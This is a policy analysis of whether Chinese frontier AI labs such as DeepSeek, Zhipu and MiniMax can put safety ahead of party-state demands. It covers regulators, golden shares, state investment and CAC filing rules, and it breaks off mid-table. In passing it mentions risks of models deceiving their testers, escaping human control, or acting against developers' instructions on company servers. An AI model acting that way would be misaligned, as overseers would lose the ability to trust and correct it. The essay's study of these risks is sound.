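# Can Chinese frontier AI labs put safety ahead of political demands?

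## The question, the companies and the state bodies involved

China's frontier AI labs are the companies and institutes that train general-purpose AI models that are close to the world's best. They include start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, internet groups such as Alibaba, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai. All of them work under a party-state, where the Chinese Communist Party directs the government and has ways to steer private firms. Officials decide which chatbots can be released to the public, invest in some developers, set targets for AI adoption across the economy, and restrict which technology and people can leave the country.

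The same labs build systems that might do severe harm. Frontier risk is the risk of such harm from highly capable models, such as through aid to cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of human control. Frontier safety is the research, testing and rules meant to reduce that risk. In late January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials that AI is as transformative as the steam engine and electricity, and warned them not to let it "spiral out of control", according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Companies are therefore told both to outpace foreign rivals and to obey a growing body of rules. Most of those rules concern information control and data protection rather than catastrophic harm.

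### What would count as putting safety first

Nearly every large developer says it takes safety seriously, so what a lab gives up for safety is better evidence of its priorities than what it says. A lab prioritises safety when it chooses frontier safety and loses official favour, speed or revenue as a result. A lab would meet this standard if it held back a finished model for two months because the model gave useful answers about pathogens, while its rivals released theirs. Signing a pledge does not meet the standard until keeping the pledge involves such a loss. Keeping a model private in order to sell access to it does not meet the standard either, since that choice brings in revenue.

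The definition would fit a lab in any country, and American companies also trade off safety against speed and revenue. Official favour probably matters more in China, where the bodies that can block a launch, award a state contract or stop an engineer at the border all answer to the Communist Party.

A political demand is anything the party-state wants from a lab, whether expressed in law or informally. Censorship is the best-known example, but officials also ask for speed, wide adoption, domestic chips, secrecy and sometimes frontier safety. A demand's effect on safety depends on which of three cases it falls under.

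A political demand may coincide with frontier safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that leads on internet content and generative AI, recognises loss of control and AI-related biological risks in its latest governance framework. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, points this out in SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). A lab that tests for those dangers both pleases the regulator and reduces frontier risk. This testing is useful, but it is weak evidence of what the lab would do if the regulator lost interest.

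Required content testing may compete with frontier safety work for staff and computing power. Under standards that the CAC released in 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month, writes Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. The questions cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Labs may also test whether their models help with bioweapons, but engineers cannot do that testing while they are writing and rerunning the required questions. This would affect a start-up more than Alibaba.

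A political demand may also conflict with safety outright, so that a lab cannot satisfy both. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites reports that some DeepSeek staff had surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, and that China's leading AI researchers had been told to avoid travel to the United States. A researcher who wants to travel there to discuss dangerous capabilities with American colleagues must then either disobey or stay home.

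Conflicts between safety and political demands are the most informative cases, but they are the hardest to find because officials and companies have little reason to publicise them. Competition between the two for resources leaves more evidence in hiring, published research and the tests that accompany a release.

### The labs

What a lab could lose depends on how it makes money. Some labs sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software call the model. The internet groups make most of their money from older businesses. Labs also differ in whether they release open weights, the learned parameters of a model, for anyone to download, run and modify. A developer can shut off an API within hours, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

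| Lab | Type | Main revenue | Weights usually open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private start-up under its founder's control | API sales | Yes |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Chatbot subscriptions and API sales | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Start-up listed in Hong Kong | API sales | Yes |
| MiniMax | Start-up listed in Hong Kong | Consumer apps and API sales, much of it abroad | Mostly |
| StepFun | Start-up | API sales and models for devices | Mostly |
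| Alibaba | Listed internet group | E-commerce and cloud computing | Mostly, though not its top models |
| ByteDance | Private internet group | Advertising and e-commerce | Seldom for its main models |
| Tencent | Listed internet group | Games, advertising and payments | Some models |
| Baidu | Listed internet group | Search advertising and cloud computing | Some models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Public funding | Yes |

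DeepSeek took its first outside money in mid-2026, on terms that kept its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in charge, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). By October it had raised a further 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) from almost 30 investors. State investors supplied about 27% of that round, up from 2% of the previous one, according to ifeng's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays figures from The Information, the US technology outlet that published *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

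Z.ai, which many people still call Zhipu, used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) shows that its open platform and API brought in 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that the company spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the same period, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan. A company that spends so much more than it earns has to keep investors as well as officials content, and investors in AI companies tend to reward new models. Some of the pressure on safety at a Chinese lab would therefore exist under any government.

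The big internet groups can pay for safety work with profits from their other businesses, but those businesses also give the state more to threaten. Formal ownership is a poor measure of that leverage. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found no state equity in the listed parent or main operating entity of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu or Tencent, though state funds have taken "golden shares", stakes of about 1% with special rights, in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

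The last column of the table may be the first to go out of date. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

### What each state body wants

Lee sorts the bureaucracy into a control side and a speed side, and concedes that the division is imperfect. On the control side, the CAC has the most to do with a lab's daily work. It oversees content rules, algorithm registration, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. A generative AI service for the Chinese public needs a filing (备案), which is a registration with the CAC that follows a security assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards the CAC relies on.

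The Ministry of State Security is further removed from the labs. It runs foreign espionage and domestic political security. It reports to the Party's top political-legal body (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Its minister, Chen Yixin, put political security first among six AI risks in a September 2026 essay. Both bodies want AI to spread without weakening the Party's control over information and public order.

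The planning and industry ministries want AI adopted quickly. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy, have leading parts in carrying out the "AI+" initiative. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The NDRC gained influence after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Chinese leaders concluded that their companies had fallen behind. Signature order is one measure of rank in Beijing, and Singer and Sheehan see the NDRC's rise in the 2023 generative AI rules, which it signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

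Local governments push in the same direction. Cheng and Lim explain that the Party judges local officials partly on measurable development, so a mayor gains from a new computing centre or a hospital that runs on DeepSeek.

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 until the CAC overtook it around 2020. The ministry now focuses more on research conduct, and it jointly issued the trial rules for institutions' ethics reviews of science and technology projects. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports. It wants valuable know-how to stay under Chinese jurisdiction, which matters to any lab considering sharing methods with foreigners or selling itself to them.

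None of these bodies has frontier safety as its main task. According to Lee, the people in China who work on it, in universities, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and around the science ministry, appear to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The roles of the growth and control ministries also overlap. MIIT co-issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the standards body that drew up China's AI safety framework. A company cannot rely on the growth ministries to protect it from the control ministries, since all of them answer to the same Party centre.

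### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who writes about *anquan* in AI may mean that a model should not help a terrorist, that it should withstand hackers, or that it should not contradict the Party on Taiwan. Often the word covers all three. It applies equally to testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and to content security, the requirement that a model not produce politically or legally forbidden output.

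In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the text as closely matching the promises that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Colville notes that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the CAC standards with the 2,000 test questions, and he infers that they understood *anquan* in the Party's sense, with political security first. The two observations are compatible, because a company can copy the wording of an international promise and still interpret its key term as its own regulator does.

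Counting uses of the word *anquan* therefore doesn't measure safety effort in China. A firm's *anquan* team may consist of censors, security engineers, or people who study whether a model deceives its testers, and readers can tell which only from a description of the team's tasks. In official texts, context can help show which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for an AI *anquan* supervision system in a passage on public security and public safety. An analyst told the China Media Project that the meeting's document was the first of its rank to refer to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content.

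The ambiguity can also help frontier safety. Someone at a Chinese lab who wants a budget to study loss of control can request it under a heading that no official opposes. But a company can use the same heading to report a larger censorship team as progress on safety. Xi's call to keep AI under "human control" is similarly ambiguous, and Lee asks whose control Xi means.

### Three readings of the evidence

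Lee thinks that the Party's control over information, data and social order crowds out frontier safety. She says Americans debate safety against speed, or how fast capabilities should advance relative to people's ability to evaluate and secure them, while the dominant Chinese debate is about control against speed. She accepts that the companies' safety work is real, but argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate danger is a violation over politically sensitive content that jeopardises its future business, and that a firm worried about this finds it hard to prioritise remote catastrophes. Zhipu's listing documents lend her some support. The Star reported that the company warned investors it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, and that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

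Colville goes further than Lee. He thinks the Party's political goals seriously constrain what individual firms and scientists can do, and he counts the use of AI to shape public opinion for an authoritarian state as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent". If she is right, labs also escape much of the outside criticism that might push them towards caution. A reader persuaded by Lee, Colville and Wang would expect frontier work to get lower priority whenever a lab has to ration staff.

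Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, see movement in the other direction, with experts and some officials bringing frontier safety into policy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) argued that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though geopolitical competition still affected how it approached the subject. He and Singer later described how this change came about. Until late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control. Senior academics with close ties to government then began to speak of catastrophic risks, and by 2025 Xi had warned the Politburo of unprecedented dangers.

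Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, has followed the same development from inside China. *AI Policy in China*, by its representative Ng (2024), describes policy as layers that run from binding regulation to softer measures. On this description, safety practices could take hold well before any law requires them.

These writers are cautious about how much has changed. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technical and policy circles were sceptical of American proposals to slow AI development, though some influential policy experts voiced growing concern in conversation. Singer and Sheehan also describe a cycle that could undo the gains, in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. They warned that after DeepSeek's success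 in early 2025, companies that had enjoyed wide latitude over frontier safety might hesitate to depart from the Party's unwritten norms. Whether that hurts safety depends on what the norms come to include. If the Carnegie view is right, more of the state's demands will coincide with frontier safety over time.

Legal scholars Cheng and Lim start from the bargaining between firms and officials, and divide the Chinese state's dealings with AI companies into three roles. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake or none. As a regulator, it often works through local governments, which hand out subsidies and enforce rules selectively. As a buyer of AI systems, it tightly controls its own data. Companies push back and help write the rules. Baidu and others quietly lobbied against the draft generative AI rules of 2023, and the CAC softened them. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*,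 reaches a similar view through an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the result managed pluralism.

Applying this account to frontier safety means extending it beyond Cheng and Lim's evidence. Their cases concern driverless taxis, delivery drones and facial recognition, and the 15 "national champions" in their sample include none of the five start-ups in the table. They also acknowledge that firms often comply through "internalized awareness of political expectations", which leaves no written record. The freedom that lets a company run more tests than the state demands also lets it run fewer. If firms do keep real agency, labs under identical rules should differ considerably in how they handle frontier risk, and their founders, customers and rivals should explain the differences.

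## Party organisations, state shareholdings and state money inside the companies

Officials can influence a lab from inside the company as well as through regulators. Communist Party members on the staff form party organisations, state funds buy shares, and founders remember what happened to companies that displeased the leadership. There is little public evidence on whether officials have ever used this influence to change a decision about frontier safety.

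### Party organisations

A party organisation is a Communist Party cell, branch or committee inside a company. Article 30 of the Party constitution requires one in every enterprise with at least three full Party members. The Party has about 100 million members and recruits at the universities where labs hire, so almost any established lab probably meets the threshold. Article 18 of the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, also requires companies to set up a party organisation and to provide the "necessary conditions" for its activities. Neither article gives the party organisation a seat on the board.

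A party organisation's powers depend on who owns the firm. Under Article 33 of the Party constitution, party organisations in state-owned enterprises discuss and decide major matters. The article gives them a weaker role in private firms, where they carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the firm in obeying the law, lead the trade union and youth league, and promote the firm's healthy development. A party secretary in a private firm could cite that wording when asking about a model release, but it does not authorise the secretary to stop one. Among the main labs, only the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state institution, where a party committee normally has more say.

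In September 2020 the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued an opinion on united front work in the private economy. United front work is the Party's effort to win over influential people outside its ranks. The opinion tells officials to strengthen ideological guidance of private entrepreneurs, build a core group of them who are dependable at critical moments, and consult business people when making policy. It mainly concerns owners' loyalty and gives nobody inside a company authority over a product.

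These texts set out what the Party expects, but there is much less evidence of what party committees do in technology firms. The best-known case is ByteDance. In April 2018 regulators closed its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, over vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen Party building, bring socialist core values into the company's technology, and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance's party secretary at the time, Zhang Fuping, was also its editor-in-chief, which gave the party organisation a direct role in content review. The case predates large language models, though, and is weak evidence of how a party committee would treat a test for bioweapons knowledge.

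Founders also have Party ties. Cheng and Lim point out that Pony Ma of Tencent and Robin Li of Baidu have held positions in national political bodies, and they cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controllers had no formal tie to the party-state. That study is about a decade old and covers none of the newer start-ups. A founder who sits in a national assembly can lobby there as well as receive instructions.

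### Golden shares

The official name for a golden share is "special management share". Cheng and Lim trace the idea to 2013, when the Party proposed such shares for state media companies that were being restructured. The state later extended them to private internet platforms. The shares' special rights can include a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments.

In April 2021 a state-owned company, WangTouZhongWen, took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main domestic unit. WangTouZhongWen's owners were a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a body linked to the state broadcaster, and a cultural investment company of the Beijing city government. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, a former CAC official. According to press accounts of the unit's charter, the stake also carries a say over business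 strategy, investment plans, mergers and senior appointments, and powers over content on the Chinese platforms. ByteDance has said that the stake relates to the licences its Chinese news and video apps need and does not extend to the global parent.

The other two directors can outvote this one, so the seat is most powerful where a decision requires that director's consent. If the press accounts are right, the director can address matters including strategy and investment, both of which could cover an AI team's safety budget. But the seat's stated purpose and the director's background suggest that it is meant for overseeing content. A stake in one unit may also give little direct influence over models that another unit develops.

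The stakes at Alibaba and Tencent are similar. In January 2023 a company linked to the CAC's fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba digital media unit. The fund has also taken a small stake in a Tencent subsidiary. According to Cheng and Lim, public disclosures suggest that such arrangements often give the investor formal access to the board but no role in daily operations.

No golden share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun or Baidu. The evidence is firmest for MiniMax, which disclosed before its listing that it wholly owned its six major operating subsidiaries, including the Shanghai unit that develops its foundation models. The absence of reports is weaker evidence when a company is private and publishes less.

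A larger minority stake can give the state a voice in a company's research priorities. Cheng and Lim describe how China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms group, agreed to buy 15% of the speech-technology company iFlytek. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategic committee with at least one director nominated by China Mobile. The committee advises the board on long-term strategy, major investments and research priorities. A state shareholder with such a seat could ask the company to spend more on safety research, or to spend the money on a faster release instead.

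### State money at Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek

Ordinary state investment gives officials a different kind of influence. The prospectus for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, identifies the owners behind its larger shareholders. Eight of those shareholders are funds that drew most of their money from a local government.

| Government behind the fund | Share of Zhipu after the listing |
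|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 3.57% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 1.88% |
| Pudong New Area, Shanghai | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai city | 1.88% |
| Beijing city | 1.81% |
| Hangzhou city | 1.31% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 1.13% |
| Chengdu high-tech zone | 1.13% |

Together the eight funds held about 14.6%, and a fund financed by the national social security system held another 1.5%. State investors also bought shares in the listing itself. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens, included Beijing's main state-owned capital.

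These holdings bring little formal control. Zhipu's founders and the staff shareholding vehicles they run held about 30% and had agreed to vote together. Changing a Chinese company's charter takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and the founders' group would have just over that if only it and the eight local funds voted. Early investors' special rights, such as nominating directors and receiving extra information, ended when the company listed. The funds' 14.6% of Zhipu therefore carries less formal power than the 1% stake in ByteDance's domestic unit.

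The timing of the state's investment in Zhipu matters more than the voting rights that came with it. Zhipu's early money came largely from venture funds and technology companies such as Meituan, Ant and Tencent. In 2024 it spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, seven times its revenue. That December it raised 1.92 billion yuan, 91% of it from funds backed by the local governments of Wuqing, Haidian and Daxing. Local governments paid for research that Zhipu's sales could not cover, which gives the company good reason to keep them content.

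Those governments' shareholdings are more likely to hurry a lab than to slow it down, because they probably want much the same from their shares as a private fund would. Investors in the last private round paid about 43% less than the Hong Kong offer price, so the listing gave them a paper gain of about 74%. Chinese law bars existing shareholders from selling for a year after a listing, in this case until January 2027. A district government with such a holding gains if a new model lifts the share price and loses if a safety delay lowers it. David Lin of SCSP adds in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that more than thirty provincial-level governments are backing rival AI companies, and that each wants the credit for the next DeepSeek.

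The state is also a customer. Zhipu sells to public bodies, and its prospectus describes one such product, a system that monitors a city's bus traffic. Local government funds have helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises, according to The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. In the first half of 2025, models installed on customers' own machines brought in 85% of revenue, and the five largest customers accounted for 40%. A year later most revenue came through the open platform and API, so Zhipu probably now depends less on a few large institutional buyers.

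In its prospectus, Zhipu lists failing to keep its technology up to date first among the major risks for investors. Chinese AI regulation comes seventh, because future rules could impose new obligations and harm the business. The risks are not ranked, but their order fits a company whose most immediate worry is its competitors. The prospectus also shows that official approval has market value. Zhipu attributes the rise in its valuation between two funding rounds in 2024, from about 7 billion to 12 billion yuan, mainly to its chatbot, and stresses that the chatbot was among the first in China to complete the regulatory filing.

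Zhipu is now seeking much more money at home, through a planned share sale in Shanghai that would raise 15 billion yuan. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at 724 million yuan and its adjusted net loss at 3.18 billion, so the sale would cover almost five years of losses at that rate. The company, whose legal name was then Knowledge Atlas Technology, would spend 12 billion yuan on foundation models, 2 billion on its model platform and 1 billion on working capital, according to its *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026). The plan has no separate heading for safety, though the foundation-model budget could include it. The same document calls the listing a response to "national development strategies". The sale needs approval from the Shanghai exchange and the national securities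 regulator. Shareholders approved the plan in June 2026, and the preparatory supervision that precedes a mainland listing was complete by early July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026).

Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls the company through a class of shares with extra votes. He held 23.6% of the shares and 71% of the votes at the end of June 2026, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service. Alibaba held 12.7% of the shares but only 3.8% of the votes. The games company miHoYo and Tencent held smaller stakes before the listing, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. None of these large holders is a state body. Yan's extra votes do not count on certain reserved matters, and three of the nine directors are independent, as MiniMax set out before listing. On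 ordinary business, however, he can outvote all other shareholders combined. Neither state funds nor commercial investors could therefore use their votes to stop him from holding back a model for safety reasons, or to make him hold one back.

DeepSeek avoided outside capital for years, but the state's role in its funding has since grown quickly. In June 2026 Lin described advanced talks on a $7.35 billion investment led by China's state-backed National AI Fund. He thought DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors because they could provide scarce computing power as well as money, and that this explained the preference better than political loyalty did. According to figures relayed by ifeng, state investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan, a little over a quarter of the total, in the round reported in October. Reports in November named 31 investors. The state investors' share of the money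 raised is not their share of the company, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept control.

An investor may gain more influence by supplying computing power than by holding shares. DeepSeek needs computing power to train and test its models, and an investor who supplies it could favour some uses over others. Founder control makes it easier for officials to apply informal pressure, because they have only one person to persuade.

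### Punishment and favour

Government action against technology companies shaped founders' expectations more than anything that happened in a boardroom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Soon afterwards the authorities halted the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Lin reads the episode as a message that Beijing would decide what happened to the winners of market competition. The campaign spread to other companies, including the ride-hailing firm Didi. Days after Didi listed in New York in mid-2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app, and in 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan.

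The official grounds were financial regulation for Ant, competition law for Alibaba, and data and network security for Didi. None of them mentioned a speech or disloyalty. Other executives therefore had to guess which conduct had led to the punishment and whether their own might be punished next.

The leadership later showed favour just as publicly. Liang was among Xi Jinping's guests at a symposium for private business leaders in February 2025, and the organisers seated him prominently near Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei. Such an invitation gives a founder access and protection, which he can later lose. Local officials and state banks also learn from it which companies the leadership values.

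In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Lin notes that Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed acquisition; this one had closed in December 2025. Manus built products on other companies' models and was not a frontier lab, but the order affects any Chinese founder who hoped to sell to a foreign buyer. Together with travel limits on some staff, it makes the Chinese system harder to leave and good relations with officials at home more valuable.

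Uncertainty can make such punishments more effective than a clear rule would. Suppose Zhipu's managers think a political offence would have a 1% to 10% chance of losing them the Shanghai listing. If they count the whole 15 billion yuan as lost, the expected loss is between 150 million and 1.5 billion yuan, so a precaution that costs 50 million yuan is worth taking even at the low end. The managers do not need to know exactly what is forbidden, and no official has to tell them what to do. This would help explain the unwritten compliance that Cheng and Lim describe.

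A start-up can have even more at stake than this sum suggests. When Zhipu first applied to list in Hong Kong in mid-2025, its early investors suspended their right to make the company buy back their shares. That right would have revived if the regulators or the exchange had refused the listing, or if Zhipu had failed to list within twelve months. Zhipu had raised more than 8 billion yuan from private and state-backed investors before the listing and had already spent over half of it, so a refusal could have led investors to demand more money than it had left.

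To comply in advance, managers also need some idea of what would offend officials. Past punishments give them plenty of examples involving political content, foreign ownership, data and public criticism of regulators. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have been punished because its model could help someone make a pathogen. A founder who learns from past cases would therefore spend heavily on content review and think hard before selling abroad, but learn little about frontier risk. This could change quickly if there were a serious accident or if Beijing publicly punished a careless developer. Founders who expect either event already have a selfish reason to test their models.

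### Whether these channels decide safety choices

Some analysts believe the Party's reach into companies leaves little room for independent choices of any kind. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector and does not tolerate independent centres of power. On this view, Yan's 71% voting share at MiniMax matters little, because no founder would vote against the Party's wishes. The halted Ant listing supports the argument, since Ma's position as founder did not protect him.

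That argument is convincing for open conflicts with the leadership, but most safety decisions don't involve one. For example, a team might decide whether to spend another two weeks testing a model for cyberattack skills, or whether to remove some virology papers from the training data. Officials may never hear of these choices. Knowing that the Party can overrule a founder isn't enough to predict what the founder will do when no one in the Party has expressed a preference.

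The opposing view is that officials use these channels mainly to control content and ownership and to secure loyalty, and the documented cases fit it better. ByteDance's party secretary was its editor-in-chief. The golden shares at ByteDance and Alibaba are in units with news, video or other media businesses, and the CAC's own fund backs them. The 2020 opinion concerns entrepreneurs' loyalty, and the Manus order concerned foreign ownership. There is no public record of a party committee, a golden-share director or a state fund ordering a lab to run a dangerous-capability test, to skip one, or to release a model against its safety team's advice.

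The lack of any recorded intervention in safety testing is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because few people would see one and those who did would have reason to keep quiet. A phone call from a district official, for example, would not appear in any filing. Private start-ups also disclose less than large listed groups, so an intervention at DeepSeek or Moonshot would be particularly hard to detect. Still, journalists and researchers have uncovered golden shares, board appointments and travel limits. If officials routinely intervened in safety testing, some evidence of it would probably have surfaced.

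These channels can affect safety through money and attention even if officials never discuss it with a lab. Local funds that want a rising share price add to the pressure for quick releases. Lin stresses that this pressure comes from the market as much as from the state, and cites the price war that ByteDance began in May 2024 by cutting the price of its Doubao model by 99%. A lab that earns almost nothing on each query has less to spend on work that customers do not see. State investors could ease the problem by accepting slower returns or by making testing a condition of funding. The prospectuses and funding reports describe investors' stakes, votes and returns, but no conditions about testing.

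Beijing could also use these channels to demand frontier safety. The CAC already has a former official on the board of ByteDance's domestic unit, and local governments own part of Zhipu. If Beijing wanted every leading lab to test for loss of control before a release, that director and those shareholders could ask for the results without any new law. The state would have less formal leverage at MiniMax, where Yan, the founder, can outvote everyone else, but he too needs licences, computing power and access to China's capital markets.

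## Approval to launch: what regulators test before a model reaches the public

Chinese regulators must clear a chatbot before the public can legally use it. Party organisations and state investors mostly work informally and leave few records, but this clearance depends on published rules with test questions and pass marks. The rules show fairly exactly what officials check, which is almost entirely content security.

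### Which models need clearance

The CAC and six other state bodies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, whether through an app or an API. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

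Under the exemption, a Beijing start-up can train and test a large chatbot, and let its own engineers write code with it, for as long as it likes without a filing. A version for customers abroad also falls outside the rules. The Measures do not mention open weights, so it is unclear from the text whether putting a model online for download counts as offering a service.

The exemption gives labs room to experiment, but some frontier risks arise before launch. Thieves could copy the weights, or the model could act against its developers' instructions on the company's own servers. Even a good test at launch comes too late to prevent either.

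If the start-up offers its model to the public, Article 4 governs what the model may produce. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values the Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans obscenity, discrimination, the promotion of terrorism, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as its producer. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service in serious cases.

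### Training data and the softened draft of 2023

The start-up first meets these rules when it collects training data. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. All data sources would also have had to comply with the government's information controls and reflect core socialist values, according to The Star. Early Chinese developers trained on open models such as Meta's Llama, which were themselves trained partly on data from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that carry material China censors. Losing that material would have set the developers back months.

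Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to the draft, while companies lobbied in private. Baidu had an obvious interest because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft appeared. Under Article 7 of the final text, providers need only "employ effective measures" to improve the quality of their data. The information controls apply to output that the general public can see.

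The companies' victory was partial, because within eight months the standards committee TC260 had put limits on training data into a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The committee told developers to reject any data source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and not to train on information that Chinese law blocks. The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, left out the ban on blocked information but kept the 5% limit. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud also helped draft both documents, as did Zhipu with the first and DeepSeek with the second.

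Chinese AI firms can therefore change a political demand that threatens to slow them down, which supports the view that they have more freedom than outsiders assume. This is less reassuring about safety, because the reported objections concerned feasibility and delay, and companies could object to an expensive test for bioweapons knowledge on the same grounds.

### Filing with the CAC

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning services that could shape opinion or help people organise. A general chatbot open to everyone almost certainly qualifies.

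The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company must explain to officials how its algorithm works and update the entry when the algorithm changes. Under 2023 rules on synthetic media, a firm that only supplies the technology for another company's service must also file, as lawyers at Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

Filing the generative AI service itself is a separate step. The start-up applies through the CAC's local office and submits its security assessment report. Under TC260's 2024 document, it can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. One person can fill two of these roles.

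A company that builds an app on a model with a filing only needs to register the app locally. Under the 2024 document, providers who use someone else's foundation model must also choose one with a filing. A filing therefore makes a model more valuable to other Chinese businesses. Foreign companies also need partners with filed models. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), Apple won approval to launch its AI features in China on the condition that it build in Alibaba's Qwen model and work with Baidu's search engine.

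Officials have let hundreds of generative AI services complete filing rather than using it to keep the market small. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 services that completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's next notice reports 72 more for March and April.

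Typical waiting times are much harder to establish. The Measures set no deadline for a decision, and the CAC announces how many filings have been completed but not how long labs waited. A start-up with one main product has more to lose from a delay than Alibaba, but nobody can calculate that loss from the published figures.

Checks continue after launch, so a lab that wants to avoid trouble with the CAC has to keep working on content after it has its filing. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Carnegie account of specialised CAC teams that audited models with "a strong focus" on answers to politically sensitive questions. They also describe a CAC campaign between April and July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of political and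 pornographic content. The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### The question banks

The 2025 standard took effect on 1 November that year. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 test questions, including a minimum number for each of the 31 risks.

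| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
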